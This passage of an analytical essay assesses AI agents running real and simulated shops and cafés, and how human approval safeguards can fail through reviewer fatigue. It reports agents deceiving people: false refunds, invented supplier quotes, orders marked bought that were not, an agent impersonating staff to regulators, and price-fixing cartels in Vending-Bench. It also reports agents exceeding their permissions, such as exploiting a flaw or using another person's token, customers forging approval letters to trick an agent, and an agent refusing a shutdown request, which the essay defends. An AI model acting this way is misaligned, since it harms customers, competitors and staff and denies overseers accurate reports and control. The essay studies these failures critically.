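If reviewers get worse with every request, adding more approvals can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this by comparing a safeguard that asks a person to approve five actions with one that asks about 300. By the 300th request, the person is approving out of habit, and the dangerous action gets through. At the kiosk, nearly 70 people requesting individual brands of crisps could have worn out the approver within a morning, so the reporters would hardly have needed to trick anyone.

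Attackers may deliberately tire out human reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks.

Reviewers also need enough information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, in many cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems. A purchase request for the kiosk could have a similar fault if it listed the item and its cost but not the price Claudius intended to charge. An approver might reasonably accept a $500 console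 that a customer had agreed to buy for $550, but refuse the same console if Claudius planned to give it away as a prize.

People seem to take more care over larger decisions. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual actions. Some of those users must have wanted the work done differently, so not every rejected plan contained a mistake. Still, the difference suggests that a manager might do better with one weekly list of Claudius's proposed purchases, with costs and selling prices, than with separate requests, because a games console would stand out among crisps and soft drinks.

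*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to cut the number of decisions people must make. Software first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The sorting depends on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. For the kiosk, the forbidden list might include selling below cost and ordering weapons or tobacco. Claudius could restock familiar snacks by itself, up to a weekly limit. A person would decide on new products, expensive orders, contracts and any claim that the shop was under new management.

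Those are ordinary controls, and most would be just as useful with a human shop assistant. They depend on somebody drawing up the lists well. If the forbidden list is too long, the shop can't respond to its customers, and if the automatic list is too generous, cheats will find whatever is on it.

The owner also has to know whether the person approving the agent's proposals is paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that when a person approves everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows. It recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they change or reject a proposal. It also recommends testing whether reviewers notice planted proposals with serious errors, which the system blocks before they can do any harm. A shop could do this easily by occasionally adding a fake order for a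 games console to the weekly list and checking whether the reviewer approves it.

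## How later agents did on similar work

The newsroom kiosk ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which date from 2025, and AI companies have released much stronger models since. Agents built on newer models should do better at similar jobs if the kiosk failed because of those two models, but should keep making the same mistakes if it failed because of something all such agents share. Later agents have repeated some of Claudius's mistakes, and some of their new mistakes are close to the opposite of what Claudius did.

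### A second group of journalists

The closest thing to a repeat came in mid-2026, when Andon Labs let about 25 editors and reporters at the business magazine Fortune try an agent called Vendo. Its job was to buy things that attendees at a Fortune conference in Arizona would need. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the staff immediately tried to break it.

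They had little success. Vendo refused to buy firearms, marijuana or edible insects. It also rejected a fake letter on hotel letterhead that one editor had used Claude to write. The letter named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. When another staff member asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, it refused.

The letter is the most relevant of these, since forged papers caused the newsroom's second version to fail. Vendo's refusal to shut down was reasonable, because a customer had no more right to switch it off than Long had to suspend sales at the kiosk. Its owner does need an off switch that works without the agent's consent. The insects are harder to count as a success, because Americans can buy them legally and Vendo may just have turned away a customer with unusual tastes.

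Vendo did much worse at the job itself. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and marked some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, said the agent is very good with a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" when people ask for a hundred things in parallel.

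The false records resemble Claudius's claim to have left cash for a journalist, but they could do more harm. Someone who believes an item is on its way has no reason to order it elsewhere. Ordinary software could prevent most of these errors by marking an item as bought only when the supplier's confirmation arrives, regardless of what the agent writes in its notes.

It is tempting to conclude that newer agents have stopped falling for tricks. But the Fortune test was different from the Journal's in several ways:

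- Fortune had about 25 testers, and the Journal had nearly 70.
- Vendo bought goods for an event. Lichtenberg doesn't mention it setting prices, and an agent that sells nothing can't mark everything down to zero.
- The Journal's run lasted three weeks. Lichtenberg doesn't give a length for Fortune's, or describe anything like Long's campaign of more than 140 messages.
- Fortune's own conference depended on some of the orders, so its staff had a reason to let Vendo get on with the job.
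- Andon Labs had already seen the Journal's tricks and could have prepared for them. Lichtenberg names neither the model behind Vendo nor any safeguards around it, so a better model may not deserve the credit.

The most important difference is probably how persistent people were with the agents. The newsroom's agents also rejected Long's forged minutes at first, but later gave in. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo rejected the hotel letter, but doesn't mention the editor answering its objections.

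The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose each of the 25 journalists made one serious, independent attempt to trick Vendo, with an 11% chance of success. All 25 would still fail about 5% of the time, since 0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05. So the absence of a successful trick at Fortune doesn't rule out an 11% success rate per attempt. At that rate, 70 journalists who tried twice each would almost certainly trick the agent at least once.

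### The shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the company rented the premises for three years and told Luna to run a profitable shop, giving it $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. Luna had far more to do than Claudius did. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff.

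The shop has not made a profit. By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGATE reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. Although a human clerk was there, buying a soft drink called Olipop meant ordering it by telephone from Luna, which replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

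The $40,000 drop may well understate the cost. Luna hired two full-time workers, whose pay alone would exceed $30,000 over five months at San Francisco's minimum wage of just over $19 an hour. That leaves very little for rent, stock and the AI model, so Andon Labs is probably paying some of the bills separately.

Humans still do a good deal of the work at Andon Market. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and restock the shelves. One of them, Felix, told IEEE Spectrum in an interview also quoted by Slashdot that it was almost as if he ran the store "and then there's an AI that has a checklist." He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps asking him to remove a loose coaster that is actually an electrical cover.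 Still, he calls Luna a "decent manager" and likes its flexibility about time off.

Accounts differ on who makes the decisions. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says the agent makes dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, orders and staff schedules, mostly without human input, and takes problems it can't solve to "the Board". SFGATE's reporter wrote that humans still have to rubber-stamp any decision Luna makes.

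Luna's best-documented decision, the dismissal in August of an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, fits neither account. According to Stan, Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but did nothing more until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

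Humans started and finished that process, so they did much more than just approve it. The episode also resembles Claudius's discounts, because Luna had a sensible rule but exempted someone from it for months, although in Luna's case nobody had invented a Soviet backstory.

Andon Labs limits the harm such decisions can do by employing the staff itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so nobody's livelihood depends on Luna's judgement alone. That seems sensible, but it also means Luna isn't responsible for one of the hardest parts of running a shop.

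### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month and put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge. Human baristas make the coffee. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakery wholesalers.

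Mona handled daily ordering badly. It bought too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a small café. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

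Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window. She said Mona completely forgets an old order once it drops out of the window. This explanation works better here than it did for the newsroom, because an agent that can't see its past orders is likely to repeat them. It explains the eggs less well, unless information about the kitchen's equipment had also dropped out of the window.

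A more serious failure got less attention. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Those employees could have faced questions about statements they never made, and a spending limit would not have prevented the emails. Lukas Petersson told Fortune that the café later drew the attention of Sweden's labour protection authorities and passed their inspection. Passing is reassuring about the working conditions, but it does little to show whether Mona can be trusted to write to officials.

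The boom in the PYMNTS headline was 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in sales over the first two weeks, or around $333 a day. The boom had faded by November, when Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. With nine purchases a day, they would have to average $37 each to match the early sales.

The café's budget also shrank quickly. By May, less than $5,000 remained of more than $21,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026). The newspaper says much of the money went on one-time setup costs. That is far more plausible than Landymore's explanation, which blames needless supplies, because gloves and napkins are cheap.

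Tuutti also reports that on many days Mona's token costs, the charges for the text the model reads and writes, equal or exceed the café's revenue. This mostly reflects how few customers the café has, since a human manager's wages would exceed the revenue from nine purchases by much more.

Neither business is a fair test of AI management, because many new shops and cafés lose money under human managers and neither business was compared with a similar one run by a person. The owners may also not need a profit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in Andon Market beyond marketing the start-up behind it, and admits that reporting on the dismissal helps the company do that.

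The two businesses do show that agents in 2026 could still lose track of their own orders and policies, even without hostile customers to confuse them.

### Petersson's claim about human shopkeepers

Petersson is much more positive about vending machines. He told the Fortune conference that the one in Anthropic's office was doing so well after six months that it had become boring. After a year, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He put full automation at zero years away for a vending machine company, perhaps two for something like Walmart, and perhaps five for health care. He expects the delay to come from regulation and unpredictable physical work rather than a lack of intelligence.

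His company sells this idea. *Andon Labs*, a profile on Y Combinator's website, describes the firm's business as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide "a mirage". According to Slashdot, Andon Labs announced Pion in September 2026. The platform, a research preview with a waiting list, lets other people hand their companies over to AI agents. Petersson has probably watched more agent-run shops than anyone else, so his opinion deserves some weight, but as a founder of Andon Labs he has a commercial interest in promoting autonomous agents.

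He also cited no human result to compare with the agent's. A human may not have had much room to do better, given how little these machines sell. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines, more than 500 users and total sales of just over $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine before the cost of stock.

Andon Labs' own simulation, Vending-Bench 2, gives a better reason to doubt him. It is the successor to the simulated vending business that Backlund and Petersson described in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the test in its summary *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent runs the business for a simulated year, handling stock, prices, daily fees and negotiations with suppliers, some of them adversarial. The main score is the average of five runs.

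Each run starts with $500, and the score is the final bank balance. Gemini 3 Pro held the record at $5,478.16 until Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,017.59 in February 2026, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,181.87 by July, so the record doubled in about eight months. Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in the year, more than five times as much. Andon Labs knows how the simulation works, so an ordinary person might earn far less than that. Still, the gap suggests that agents have a lot to learn about the one business Petersson considers finished.

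A high score is also weak evidence of how an agent would cope with reporters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked second on this benchmark, behind Gemini 3 Pro, while it was running the second version of the newsroom experiment, and it still ended up giving everything away.

### Cartels instead of free snacks

The way newer models earned their money is more worrying than the amount. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the agent's instructions were to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". Opus 4.6 told a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't, and deceived suppliers about its purchase history.

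Opus 4.6 was equally ruthless in Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents run competing machines at the same location. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, then boasted, "My pricing coordination worked!" It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. The article adds that it sold rivals chocolate bars at a considerable markup when they were desperate for stock.

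Claudius gave its stock away despite being told to make a profit. Opus 4.6 received a much more forceful version of that instruction and broke the rules to follow it, including by fixing prices with competitors. Such agreements are illegal in the United States, so a real owner could face prosecution for something the agent recorded as a success.

This kind of failure would also be harder for an owner to notice, because free snacks show up as losses in the accounts within a day, while a cartel increases profits. A minimum price would have saved much of the newsroom's money, but it wouldn't prevent a cartel, whose prices are too high rather than too low. It would be better to give the agent no way of contacting its competitors and to have a person check a sample of its messages to suppliers and customers.

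There are two reasons to be cautious about the Opus 4.6 result. First, the model was told to do "whatever it takes," which is an unwise instruction to give any manager. Second, Manthorpe reports that the model worked out that it was in a simulation, and it might treat real customers better than simulated ones. Nobody should rely on that, though, because an agent could also mistake a real shop for a simulation.

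Later models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Opus 4.8 a step forward in alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want) but a step back in performance. It still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors. The bad behaviour then returned with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model falsely told a supplier that another distributor was quoting a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. When Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 started any price-fixing. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

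TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes. It paid customers just $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, or about $1.42 per simulated year. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but later moved towards similar schemes. This is hard to blame on ignorance, because Opus 5 had identified the legal problem itself. The agents in Anthropic's office, by contrast, probably didn't know that onion futures were illegal.

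Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GPT-5.6 Sol also proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first in the July round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 the highest balance, at $11,182, but that is its score when running the business alone.

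Honesty may have reduced Opus 4.8's earnings in this simulation, but the models differ in many other ways, and the July contest suggests that breaking more agreements doesn't necessarily increase profit. A cleaner test would give one model two sets of instructions, one demanding profit by any means and the other demanding profit within the law, and compare how much money it made and how often it lied under each. The difference between the two results would be more useful than the leaderboard to anyone planning to use an agent.

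### What wider tests measure

Running shops is a small part of what agents do, and tests of other work show much faster progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) on the longest tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, just after Anthropic released the model that first ran the newsroom kiosk. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. METR estimates that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year.

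Most of those tasks involve software, and completing half of them is a low standard for a business, which needs to charge the right price much more than half the time.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary commerce. It gives agents freelance projects that clients once paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

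In December 2025, the 2.5% score was much better evidence for Wilkins's verdict on AI and real-world economic tasks than anything that happened at the kiosk. A year later, that verdict is out of date for a large share of freelance projects, though an agent that falls short on nearly six in ten still needs somebody to check its work.

Epoch AI (November 2026) set a harder standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* It gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own research work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task, though Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would be a problem in a model that supervises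 another.

The freelance and research results are compatible. Work that satisfies a client who wants a finished product can still fall below the standard of a demanding employer such as Epoch AI, which would turn down many competent freelancers.

None of these tests measures resistance to hostile customers. The people who set the tasks want the agent to finish them, and no one forges a client memo to mislead it. Vending-Bench 2 comes closest because it includes adversarial suppliers, but it scores agents by bank balance, which doesn't measure how they would respond to a reporter who spends hours trying to take over the shop. An agent could therefore improve on every one of these tests and still be talked into giving away stock. In the studies that did use dishonest customers, even strong 2026 models often failed when the customers were persistent. So it is fair to attribute much of Claudius's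 incompetence to the limits of 2025 models, but there is far less reason to think that later agents are no longer gullible.

More capable agents can also do more damage when they exceed their permissions. In *הוא רק ביקש מקום בחדר כושר. סוכן ה־AI פתח במתקפת סייבר*, וייזברג (2026) reported for Globes that an agent in Australia, asked only to book a gym class, exploited a security flaw and removed another person from the waiting list. Opus 4.6 used another person's access token without permission during testing. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (October 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, a reason that weakens with each new release.
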